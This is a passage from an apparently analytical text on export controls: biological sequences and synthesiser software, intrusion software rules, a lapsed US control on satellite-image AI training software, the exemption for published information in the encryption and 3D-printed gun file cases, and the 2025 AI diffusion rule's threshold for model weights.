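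The rule does not apply when a government has refused an unlisted item under a catch-all control, although members are encouraged to share information about those refusals. This exception limits the rule because an unlisted item has no agreed description that would let two governments tell they are discussing the same sale. The rule also depends on members telling each other what they have refused, and a state applying to join must set up a system for sharing this information that protects commercial secrets.

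The Group is better placed than Wassenaar to keep its lists current. Russia is not a member, and Brockmann finds that the Group has reached consensus on list changes more consistently than the other regimes. It can also adopt a change between meetings by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects within a set time. Observers still complain that the Group meets only once or twice a year and adds emerging technologies slowly.

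### Sequences and the software that builds them

Synthetic biology, the design and construction of genetic material, is harder to control with these lists than ordinary trade in cultures. A laboratory can now have a machine build a molecule from a sequence stored as text in a computer file.

An export control can define genetic sequences by origin, effect or both. Origin is easier to check, because an exporter can compare a sequence with the known genome of a listed virus. Effect is closer to what governments worry about, but it must be predicted. The Australia Group uses origin alone for viruses. For bacteria and fungi, a gene must be both specific to a listed organism and dangerous.

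The test of danger also varies. The main control covers sequences "likely" to make an organism better able to cause harm, while the awareness-raising part of the plant list covers sequences "known" to do so. An exporter can look up whether a sequence is known to have this effect, but judging whether it is likely to takes a biologist, and two biologists may well disagree.

This leaves a gap for harmful sequences that are not specific to any listed organism, such as one designed on a computer that has no close natural relative. Unless such a sequence codes for a listed toxin or part of one, the genetic-element entries do not seem to cover it, and a government would have to rely on a catch-all control. The Group could close the gap by defining sequences by effect alone, but a laboratory might then have to predict what every unfamiliar piece of DNA does before sending it to a colleague abroad,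 so the drafters' reluctance to go that far is understandable.

The Group has instead put controls on nucleic acid synthesisers and their software. The biological equipment list covers automated synthesisers designed to make continuous strands longer than 0.5 kilobases, or 500 genetic letters. In 2021 members added software designed for these machines that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

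Australia Group members discussed the software control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and adopted it by the silence procedure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). The American version took effect on 5 October as ECCN 2D352. The law firm Sidley notes in *New BIS Controls Added for Biotech Software Could Trigger CFIUS Filing* that the bureau had proposed the control the year before the Group acted. The US rule in the Federal Register (2021) also controls the know-how for developing such software.

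The entry defines the software by what it can do, which the pathogen entries could not do for pathogens, so it does not list products by name. But it covers only software designed for a controlled synthesiser. A program that only suggests sequences, and leaves the user to have them made, seems to fall outside it, which would exclude many AI models for biology.

The entry also does not cover software in the public domain, which the list defines as available without restrictions on its further dissemination. A company may need a licence to sell its synthesiser software privately to a foreign laboratory, but the same program is exempt if the company posts it for anyone to download and pass on. The related technology controls have the same exemption and another for basic scientific research.

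### Instruments that produce data for AI

In January 2025 the United States placed export controls on some of the instruments that produce biological data. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, created ECCN 3A069. It covers high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at once, and comparable cell sorters. It also covers a type of mass spectrometer specially designed to study whole proteins.

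The bureau's reasons concerned biological data and military uses of biotechnology, and had little to do with growing or spreading a pathogen. WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) quotes its statement that the instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", which can reveal how molecules, cells and organisms work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, describes the risk as biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools, which could strengthen the armed forces of countries of concern.

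The logic resembles that of the AI chip entry, 3A090. A government that finds it hard to define a dangerous AI model can instead restrict something a developer needs to make one, whether processing power or data. The flow cytometer entry even has a numerical threshold, which PolicyRisk's *Feds Crack Down on Lab Equipment Over Bioweapon Fears* reports as 26 detectors or channels. The link to harm is looser than for a fermenter, however, because hospitals and drug companies also want large biological datasets. The instrument control also doesn't cover data that researchers have already published. It would probably slow a country that wants to build its own private datasets, but it would also hinder some ordinary medical research.

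The United States adopted the control without an Australia Group decision. The Group's own position on AI has barely changed, and the sentence on AI in its June 2026 statement repeated one from July 2025 almost word for word. Members updated their lists in the meantime, but the editions in force in spring 2026 had no entry for an AI model.

Brockmann gives some reasons for this caution. When a technology changes quickly, so do the technical features that would define a list entry. Governments also may not want to give up scientific cooperation or sales before they agree on how serious the risk is. Many prefer to talk to the companies and laboratories involved and to use catch-all controls for worrying exports. He suggests that the Group should explain the limits of list-based controls more openly and rely more on other tools for transfers of know-how.

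## Controls written by software function: intrusion tools and satellite-image analysis

Officials who want to control a kind of software usually describe what it does, because software has no clock speed or species name for a list entry to use, and a developer can easily rename or rewrite a program. The Australia Group did this with programs for DNA synthesisers. Wassenaar's members tried it in 2013 for software that breaks into computers, and the United States in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The intrusion entries turned out to cover ordinary computer security work. The satellite-image entry was so specific that it probably covered very few products, and it lapsed after three years.

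### The 2013 entries on intrusion software

The Wassenaar members were aiming at surveillance tools that governments buy. According to *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the campaign group Privacy International, they wanted to license exports of internet monitoring centres and of the targeted tools known as spyware or "state trojans".

The entries for the targeted tools depend on a definition of *intrusion software*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces. A program meets it if its developer specially designed or modified it to get past a device's defences, and if it also does something intrusive:

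- Getting past the defences means avoiding detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or defeating protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the system.
- Intruding means extracting data from the device, modifying its data, or changing a program's normal path of execution so that the device runs instructions from outside.

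A note excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to trace lost equipment, among other things.

The members listed the equipment and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, the software for making such equipment, and the related know-how, but not intrusion software itself. A spyware firm might sell a police force a control console, from which officers create a hidden program, send it to a suspect's phone and read the messages it collects. The console needs an export licence, but the hidden program on the phone doesn't, so someone with an infected phone doesn't need a licence to carry it across a border.

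The know-how entry did not fit this scheme well, because it covered the technology required to develop intrusion software as well as the technology for the consoles. Under these entries, a firm could send finished intrusion software abroad without a licence, but it needed one to send its unpublished notes on how to write such software.

### The 2015 American proposal

On 20 May 2015 the bureau proposed adding the entries to American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions would have applied. Officials said they would look favourably on applications to sell to some buyers, including American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They would normally have refused a licence for anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's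 presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

Defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own networks and report the weak points, and a tester who can't get past the antivirus software will miss many of them. The critics had read the proposal correctly, since the bureau stated in it that the entries covered penetration-testing products and that the know-how entry covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

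The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, which it later grouped into three complaints in *Information Security Controls* (2021): the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate trade, and the know-how control could cripple research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports that many experts found the definition vague. According to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), commenters also told the bureau that the wording would discourage "white hat" researchers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* adds that the know-how control would have covered *proofs of concept*, short programs that show that a flaw is real.

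Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router, writes a proof of concept, and wants to send it privately to the company so that its engineers can fix the flaw before anyone uses it. On the critics' reading, she would first have needed a licence. She could have posted the same program on a public website without one, because the US regulations don't apply to published software. A control meant to make attacks harder would therefore have made it easier to report the flaw in the more dangerous way.

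Officials had expected a milder effect because they believed existing encryption controls already covered most of the products, and they planned to issue broad licences. But they admitted they did not know the rule's impact and asked the public whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research, which is presumably why they published a proposal and not a final rule.

The researchers had a much stronger argument. The definition describes a technique that criminals and hired testers both use. The difference is whether the computer's owner has given permission, and the definition doesn't mention that.

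### The 2017 exemptions

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, and a House committee also criticised it. In March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed at that year's Wassenaar meetings. The other members did not agree to that. In December 2017, after two years of negotiation, Wassenaar published three narrower changes:

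1. The entries for equipment and software now refer to "command and control", wording that security companies thought came closer to describing malicious tools.
2. The know-how entry no longer covers technology that people exchange for *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*, which means reporting a flaw so that somebody can fix it, or dealing with an attack.
3. The software entry no longer covers products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

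The exemption for disclosure and incident response mattered most to practitioners. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change after earlier worries that the old wording would seriously hinder vulnerability disclosure and threaten the sharing of the command-and-control tools behind botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

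This exemption depends on the purpose of an exchange. A researcher can send exploit code to a manufacturer who will repair the flaw without needing a licence, but may need one to sell the same code to a customer who won't. The members began with a definition based on function but had to add a test of purpose to make it workable. When the United States adopted the text, it added a note that lets the bureau request information about exempt exchanges to check that they qualify.

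### The licence exception of 2021

The bureau published its second attempt on 21 October 2021 as an interim rule, due to take effect on 19 January 2022. It then postponed that date to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). The 2013 entries therefore took more than eight years to take effect in American law. A final rule settled the details that May, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

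The new rule has the same basic structure as the 2015 proposal, but it comes with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter who meets its conditions needs no licence. The conditions depend on the buyer, the buyer's country and the expected use. They refer to Country Group D, the American list of countries that raise security or proliferation concerns or face a US arms embargo. In the October 2021 version they worked roughly as follows:

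| Buyer or use | Does ACE allow the export without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Buyers in most countries | Yes |
| A government body in a Group D country | No, except for some help with cyber incidents in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private buyer in a Group D country of security concern or under an arms embargo, such as China | No, unless the buyer belongs to a favoured category or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
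| Any buyer in the countries under the tightest US restrictions | No |
| Any buyer, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation | No |

The last row adds the test of permission that was missing from the definition. A penetration-testing company can sell its product to a bank in Brazil without a licence, but needs one if it has reason to know that the bank will use the product against a competitor.

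The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception highly fact-specific and concluded that it would help with only a narrow subset of transactions. The bureau expected the rule to have minimal impact. Its figures for 2020 cover 980 shipments under existing codes that the rule amended, and only 120 of them went to countries where the exception excludes even private buyers. This is weak evidence, since those codes cover many products besides intrusion tools. DLA Piper seems right that the exception requires paperwork, since an exporter has to establish several facts about each customer, but it is perhaps too pessimistic about the result, because the exporter will not need a licence for most customers.

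Very little is publicly known about whether these controls have reduced spyware sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), presented the rule as a measure against surveillance and other malicious activity. But the bureau had no shipping records for the new codes and had to estimate future licence applications from much broader trade figures. The exception does at least exclude the right customers, since spyware firms sell mainly to governments, and government buyers in Group D countries need a licence. But officials can still approve the sale, and a vendor in a country that has not adopted the entries doesn't need to apply for a licence.

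### Software that trains networks on satellite images

In January 2020, the United States added a much narrower function-based entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* required a licence to export certain software to any country except Canada. In *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports*, the export lawyers Wolf, Emme and Monjay called it the first dual-use control to apply explicitly to a kind of AI software.

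The entry covered geospatial imagery software specially designed to train a *deep convolutional neural network*, a type of network that scans a picture with small filters and combines what they detect over many layers. The purpose of the training had to be to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and *point clouds*, which are sets of measured points that record the shape of a surface. The software also had to meet all four of these conditions:

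1. It provides a graphical interface in which a user identifies objects in the imagery, to collect positive and negative samples. An analyst looking for military trucks might mark fifty trucks as positive samples and some sheds and empty road as negative ones.
2. It reduces the variation between the positive samples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation. The trucks then appear at about the same size, in similar colours and facing the same way.
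3. It trains the network on these samples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching its "rotational pattern".

A program that did only three of these things needed no licence under the entry. To stay outside it, a developer could have left out the graphical interface and had users enter the samples by typed commands, or sold the labelling tool and the training program as separate products. In 2015 the bureau had warned exporters of internet surveillance systems that they could not avoid the control on those systems by shipping parts they intended somebody to combine, but its geospatial rule contains no such warning.

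The entry also left out the software's most useful product, the trained network. A network trained to recognise military trucks does not train anything or provide an interface, so its developer could apparently send just the weights abroad. Wolf and colleagues point out that the rule did not cover the know-how for building the software either.

The control could also be awkward within the United States for the few firms that made such software, because American law treats showing controlled source code to a foreign employee as an export. Wolf and colleagues note that a firm would have needed a licence to release the code to a non-Canadian engineer on a work visa, even if that engineer had written it.

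### A temporary control

The bureau put the software in the 0Y521 series, a class of temporary entries it had created in 2012 for sensitive items that the regular list did not yet cover. The software's code was 0D521, where the 5 indicates a control that the United States maintains alone. Officials did not explain which security problem made the control urgent. Wolf and colleagues suspect that officials chose this route because it was faster, since the 2018 statute on emerging technologies would have required them to publish a proposal first.

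An entry in the series lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, by one year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant multilateral regime. After that it lapses unless officials move the item to a permanent entry or the responsible under secretary determines that a longer extension is in the national interest. The time limit is meant to keep unilateral controls from remaining in place for years.

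The United States made its proposal to Wassenaar in 2020, but the members did not formally meet that year because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore extended the control to January 2022 (*Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). Wassenaar's 2021 meetings were too limited to discuss the proposal properly, so the bureau used its second extension (*Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that officials were preparing to make the control permanent.

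The United States failed to obtain consensus at Wassenaar for its geospatial control, which expired in January 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Emerging Technology Division*. The page doesn't name the members that objected. The proposal's best chance of a full discussion came in 2022, when new entries had become much harder to agree on after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The geospatial control is the only one on the page that the United States adopted alone. The other 46 emerging-technology controls listed there all went through Wassenaar or the Australia Group.

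CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still lists all four conditions, along with the control's end date of 6 January 2023. Since that date the software has been classed as EAR99, the category for unlisted items, which exporters can send to most buyers without a licence.

### "Specially designed" and cumulative conditions

Both sets of entries rely on the phrase "specially designed", which the American regulations define. Exporters applying it must consider what a product's makers built it for, not everything a customer could do with it. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that the law firm Paul Hastings thought the phrase limited the geospatial control to "small slivers of technology". A general toolkit for training image-recognition networks would normally fall outside that control, even if some customers used it on satellite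 photographs.

The phrase "specially designed" did not similarly exclude penetration testers' products, which are specially designed to deliver intrusion software. The phrase separates specialised tools from general ones. That helps only if harmless users have the general tools, and in computer security they have the specialised ones too.

General-purpose software poses a different difficulty, because the evidence of what it was designed for may lie in a company's plans and marketing. If a firm adds a module for aerial photographs to its general toolkit, its lawyers have to decide whether the module is a specially designed product or another feature. A competitor might sell nearly identical code without the module and need no licence. An army that wants to find trucks in satellite images can buy the competitor's version and adapt it with modest skill.

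An entry covers fewer harmless products when a product must meet every condition in it. Wassenaar's 2013 entry on internet surveillance systems applied only to products that performed every function it listed, and it drew far fewer comments in 2015 than the intrusion entries did. But a developer can escape such an entry by removing one of the listed features. This is usually easier with software, where it can mean deleting a menu, than with hardware. Nvidia, for example, had to redesign a chip to get below the American thresholds.

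Conditions also don't help when their terms are unclear. Wolf and colleagues noted that the regulations did not define "geospatial". Some readers might limit the word to pictures from satellites and surveillance aircraft, while others might include laser scans from cars, crop monitoring, or a panoramic phone video with location data. The lawyers were equally unsure about "rotational patterns". If the phrase only means recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software may do that.

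Other terms were clear but tied to the technology of the time. The entry named deep convolutional networks, the standard choice for images in 2020. Developers now also use transformers, a different network design, for the same work. Software for training transformers would have fallen outside the entry even if the resulting models found trucks just as well, and the bureau would have had to rewrite the text to cover it.

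## The exemption for published information: encryption code and gun files

In 2020 an American firm needed a licence to sell its geospatial training software abroad, but would not have needed one if it had posted the program for anyone to download. The same exemption covers almost all the software and know-how on the control lists. The United States has made two notable exceptions, for encryption programs and for files that let a machine make a gun, and both led to long court cases.

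### What the lists exempt

The Wassenaar Arrangement puts the exemption in two notes at the front of its dual-use list, so it applies in every category. The General Technology Note deals with know-how. It puts know-how under control if an exporter's customer would require it to develop, produce or use a listed item, even if the customer could also apply it to an unlisted one. The note then releases three kinds of information:

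- Information "in the public domain", which members define as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination".
- Basic scientific research, meaning experimental or theoretical work that people do mainly to learn fundamental principles and not for a specific practical purpose.
- The minimum that an inventor has to disclose in a patent application.

The General Software Note also exempts software in the public domain, as well as software that shops sell to anyone from stock, over the counter, by post, by telephone or online, if customers can install it without much help from the supplier. A statistics package sold in a shop therefore needs no licence, even though the buyer pays for it, but the retail exemption doesn't cover a program that a supplier's engineers install in one factory. Nor does it cover encryption software, which has separate rules.

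Governments have copied these notes into their own lists. The technology note in Global Affairs Canada's *A Guide to Canada's Export Control List* (2024) is nearly identical to Wassenaar's. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) has a separate note for nuclear know-how, with the same exemptions for public information and basic research. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, the update that added the EU-only entries did not change the general notes.

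The United States keeps retail software under its export regulations but allows its export under a licence exception, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) made available for every destination except a small group of heavily restricted countries. Published software doesn't need an exception, because the regulations do not apply to it.

### Publication under American rules

The American version of the exemption is section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The current text, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), lists ways to publish technology or software, such as selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, putting documents in a public library, handing out copies at an open conference, or posting a file on a public website. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal reviewers,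 conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend to make it public once it is accepted. A chemist in Ohio can therefore email a draft paper to a reviewer in Seoul without a licence.

The next section of the regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces it, exempts technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It doesn't exempt controlled know-how that someone gives them to do the research. If a chip manufacturer shares its private production recipes with a university, the recipes stay controlled, though the laboratory can publish its own results.

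Information can count as published even if it is sold. A journal that charges thousands of dollars for a subscription can still qualify, because anybody can buy one. A download page that requires a name but admits everyone would probably qualify too. A page whose owner approves only some applicants probably would not, since the public can't get the file.

Restrictive licences are harder to classify. Under a note to Wassenaar's definition, copyright restrictions do not take something out of the public domain. In *Open-source software*, an article for Privacy International and the Open Technology Institute, Omanovic and Maurer point out that this matters for open-source programs because programmers distribute them under copyright. They conclude that Wassenaar's list does not control open-source software, but add that much depends on how each state interprets the text.

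The American section has no note on copyright. If a licence forbids certain uses of a file but lets people pass it on, it restricts use but not dissemination, so the file still seems to be published. If the licence forbids passing the file on, that looks like the kind of restriction the definition refers to. But copyright law also stops readers from copying a novel, and nobody doubts that a novel is published. The wording doesn't settle whether a file under such a licence is published, which also matters for developers who release AI weights under their own licences.

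### Why governments exempt published information

One practical reason for the exemption is that officials can do very little about a text that thousands of people already have, although they can hold a shipment of lasers at a port. Licensing each further copy would take up exporters' time without keeping the text from a foreign army. Omanovic and Maurer cite a criterion for listing dual-use items, "the ability to control effectively the export of the goods", and note that open-source software is inherently difficult to control.

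That is a good reason to exempt information that is already public, but the exemption goes further. Suppose an engineer has an unpublished design for a controlled machine tool. A control on the design might work quite well while it stays in her desk, but under the American rules she can end the control by posting the design, as long as she has the right to publish it and it isn't classified.

The case for letting people publish first rests more on the needs of research. Scientists find each other's mistakes by reading and repeating the work, and cryptographers publish source code so that colleagues can run a new cipher and try to break it. A government that required a licence before publication would slow down its own researchers as well as everyone else's, and it might end up with weaker ciphers.

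The remaining reason is legal and has mattered most in the United States. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. Officials can decide that a particular item's danger outweighs the other two reasons, but a court can overrule them on First Amendment grounds.

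### Encryption code as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US State Department licensed much of it as a munition, under the same regulations as weapons. Officials worried that the spread of strong encryption would let foreign governments and terrorists hide their communications from American intelligence. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recommended controlling the software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas the code might express.

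Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it absurd that the rules covered encryption but not *one-way hash functions*, which turn data into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that a programmer could easily build a cipher around a hash function. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one.

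Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the program, a paper about it, and a set of instructions that put the code into English. The department replied that he needed a licence for all three. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported his case, he would also have had to register as an arms dealer. He sued, and in June 1995 the department said its rules did not restrict the paper but still covered the code and the instructions.

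In late 1996 President Clinton moved licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose regulations already had an exemption for published software. Officials excluded encryption from that exemption and from the ones for fundamental research and for software that foreigners already supplied. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still excluded encryption from the exemption for university teaching. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the owner took precautions to keep people abroad from getting it.

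These controls did not apply to code printed on paper, though officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that people could easily scan. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but would need a licence to send an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. That year supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, published its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

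The control discouraged people from publishing. Junger said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, became the target of a criminal investigation. Software companies told a 1996 National Research Council study that they avoided criticising the licensing system in public because they depended on the officials who ran it. It is much less clear that the control kept strong encryption from the governments and criminals officials worried about, since they could get PGP too.

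### Bernstein and Junger in the appeals courts

FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that courts almost never reviewed export licensing decisions, and that claiming a constitutional right was about the only way to get a hearing. Bernstein made such a claim. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges ruled for him, on these grounds:

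1. Source code can be expression. Cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and it doesn't lose protection just because a computer can also run it once another program has translated it.
2. Officials had too much discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the regulations gave them no more specific criteria.
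3. Applicants had no protection against delay. Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Internal appeals had no firm deadline either, and no court could review the outcome.

The ruling was narrow. The judges said that much software is surely not expressive, and they took no position on *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. They acknowledged that the government may sometimes stop a publication that would directly and immediately harm national security, but it hadn't argued that Snuffle would.

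Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He argued that most people who obtain it want to protect their messages and that very few can read it. In his view the rules regulated conduct, because they covered encryption hardware as well as software and did not restrict printed articles. Bernstein might still have won by arguing that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but Nelson would not have let him challenge them for everyone. The majority was probably right about Snuffle, which was as much an argument as a program, but its reasoning is less convincing for a finished product whose users never look at the code.

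According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit soon agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein amended his complaint to argue that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he did not get another appeals ruling in his favour.

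*Junger v. Daley* (2000) left a more durable precedent. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges thought courts should consider what the code can do when deciding whether the government's reasons justify a restriction. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it directly and materially. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but they didn't decide whether it did in this case. The rules had just changed, so they returned the case to the district court.

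### From licences to notices

The new rules came out in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called, said they were meant to support law enforcement and national security, protect privacy and promote electronic commerce. They made it easier for American companies to sell encryption products abroad, but the government kept a right to review exports of strong encryption to foreign governments. Anyone could now post encryption source code on a public website without a licence if they notified the government.

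Programmers still had a problem with object code, because most users want a program they can run, not its source code. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) extended the same treatment to object code compiled from eligible source code. Distributors could charge only the usual cost of copying and delivery, and anyone who wanted to sell the compiled program had to use a different licence exception.

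Controls on commercial encryption products also loosened, though officials began with a threshold based on key length. The January rule carried out a Wassenaar decision that removed encryption from the general retail exemption and gave it a separate note, which released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Bureau of Industry and Security later extended mass-market treatment to longer keys. The threshold had the same weakness as the old computer limits, because ordinary customers soon needed products above it.

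In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a further rule on free compiled programs, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*. The bureau's current guidance, *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, gives the example of a free smartphone app that uses encryption. The developer either classifies the app and reports this to the bureau or asks the bureau to classify it. After this one-time step, the app is outside the regulations for as long as it is publicly available.

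Section 734.7 still excludes encryption from the general exemption for published information, but that exclusion now has a wide exemption of its own. Under the Commerce Department, the ban on posting encryption code without a licence lasted a little over three years and was replaced mostly by paperwork. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but no appeals ruling that struck down the control stayed in force. Banks, shops and software companies also needed encryption to do business online, which probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits.

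### Files for making guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation founded by Cody Wilson, posted designs for a plastic pistol, the Liberator, in May 2013. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make most of the parts from the files. Within days the State Department told Wilson that the files might be technical data under its munitions rules and that he should take them down while officials decided. He complied, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed up on file-sharing sites.

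Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, much as Bernstein had, that the government was imposing a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to let Defense Distributed post the files while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially permanently, even if the government eventually won, whereas blocking them would only delay Defense Distributed. They did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

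The government then reversed its position, settling with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreeing to let it publish. A group of states led by Washington sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. In January 2020 the government moved many civilian firearms, and the know-how for making them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's exemption for published information would have freed the posted gun files from control. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had contained only one exception to that exemption, for encryption, so officials added a second, paragraph (c), to cover the gun files. The states sued again to keep the files on the State Department's list. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order in their favour because it concluded that Congress had not allowed courts to review that kind of decision.

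Paragraph (c) keeps a file under control if all of these are true:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, under one of four entries on the Commerce list. A receiver is the part that houses the firing mechanism.
- Somebody makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format. The paragraph gives AMF, which describes a solid shape, and G-code, which tells a machine how to move, as examples.
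- It is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that would use it to make the frame, receiver or whole gun.

A gunsmith can therefore publish a book of drawings, or explain on a website how a receiver works, without an export licence. The paragraph's wording also seems not to cover files that make only a magazine or a grip. An American who gives another American a covered file on a memory stick is not exporting it, though state law might restrict the transfer.

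It is hard to tell how much this exception has achieved. It gives American websites a reason not to post gun files openly. It can't remove the copies of the Liberator files that were already on foreign servers, or stop people abroad from designing their own guns. A man in Germany released the FGC-9, one of the best-known later designs, in 2020. Nobody has good figures on how many people abroad would have printed a gun if American sites had been free to post the files, so the control may have had some unmeasured effect.

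### What the two exceptions have in common

Officials limited both exceptions by the form of the information, presumably to avoid restricting ordinary speech. For encryption they separated paper from electronic copies, and for guns they separated machine-ready files from drawings and descriptions. The gun distinction is easier to defend, because hardly anybody reads G-code to learn an idea, whereas cryptographers do read source code. But people can easily get around such a limit if they can convert one form into the other. Volunteers did this for PGP by scanning printed source code, and the software that comes with a hobby 3D printer will turn a digital drawing of an object into G-code in minutes.

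Commercial demand may explain why the government loosened its controls on encryption code but has kept its controls on gun files. Almost every company that sold online wanted strong encryption, including companies in the countries that controlled it. Far fewer businesses depend on posting gun files, so the government has faced less pressure to give up those controls.

In both cases, the control could have most of its effect only before someone posted the file. American courts are also most suspicious of controls at that stage, because stopping a first publication is a prior restraint. The Fifth Circuit treated the permanence of a posted file as a reason to leave the restriction in place while the case continued, whereas the Ninth Circuit in Bernstein's case was more worried that officials could delay a scientist's publication indefinitely.

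Under *Junger*, a government could try to justify such a control by proving that a real harm exists and that the rule would reduce it. This would be easier to prove for an unpublished file that nobody abroad could match than for one already on foreign servers. The control might also need clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to a court, which the encryption rules lacked.

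## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its exemption for published weights

In January 2025 the United States put AI model weights on its export control list. The Commerce Department's regulations already exempted published information, except for encryption and gun files. Officials decided not to add open-weight models as a third exception, so the new entry covered only weights that a developer kept private. The entry stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and the government never enforced it.

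The entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. Most of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions, and capped the computing power that most countries could buy under ordinary licences. The bureau saw the chip and weight controls as parts of one plan, because a foreign government that wants an advanced AI model can either train its own, which takes thousands of advanced chips, or obtain someone else's weights.

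### Counting the operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau put weights in the list's technology group, E, although elsewhere in the rule it describes AI models as software programs. The exemption for published material covers both technology and software, so this classification made no difference to open-weight models.

Developers had to count the operations in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, a shorter round that adapts a finished model. They could leave out the operations used to collect and sort the data. In the bureau's example of a single layer with N weights, each item of data takes 2N operations to pass forward through the layer and another 4N to calculate the corrections to the weights. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations.

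The same formula gives a fair estimate for a large language model, where each item is a token (a word or part of a word). A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

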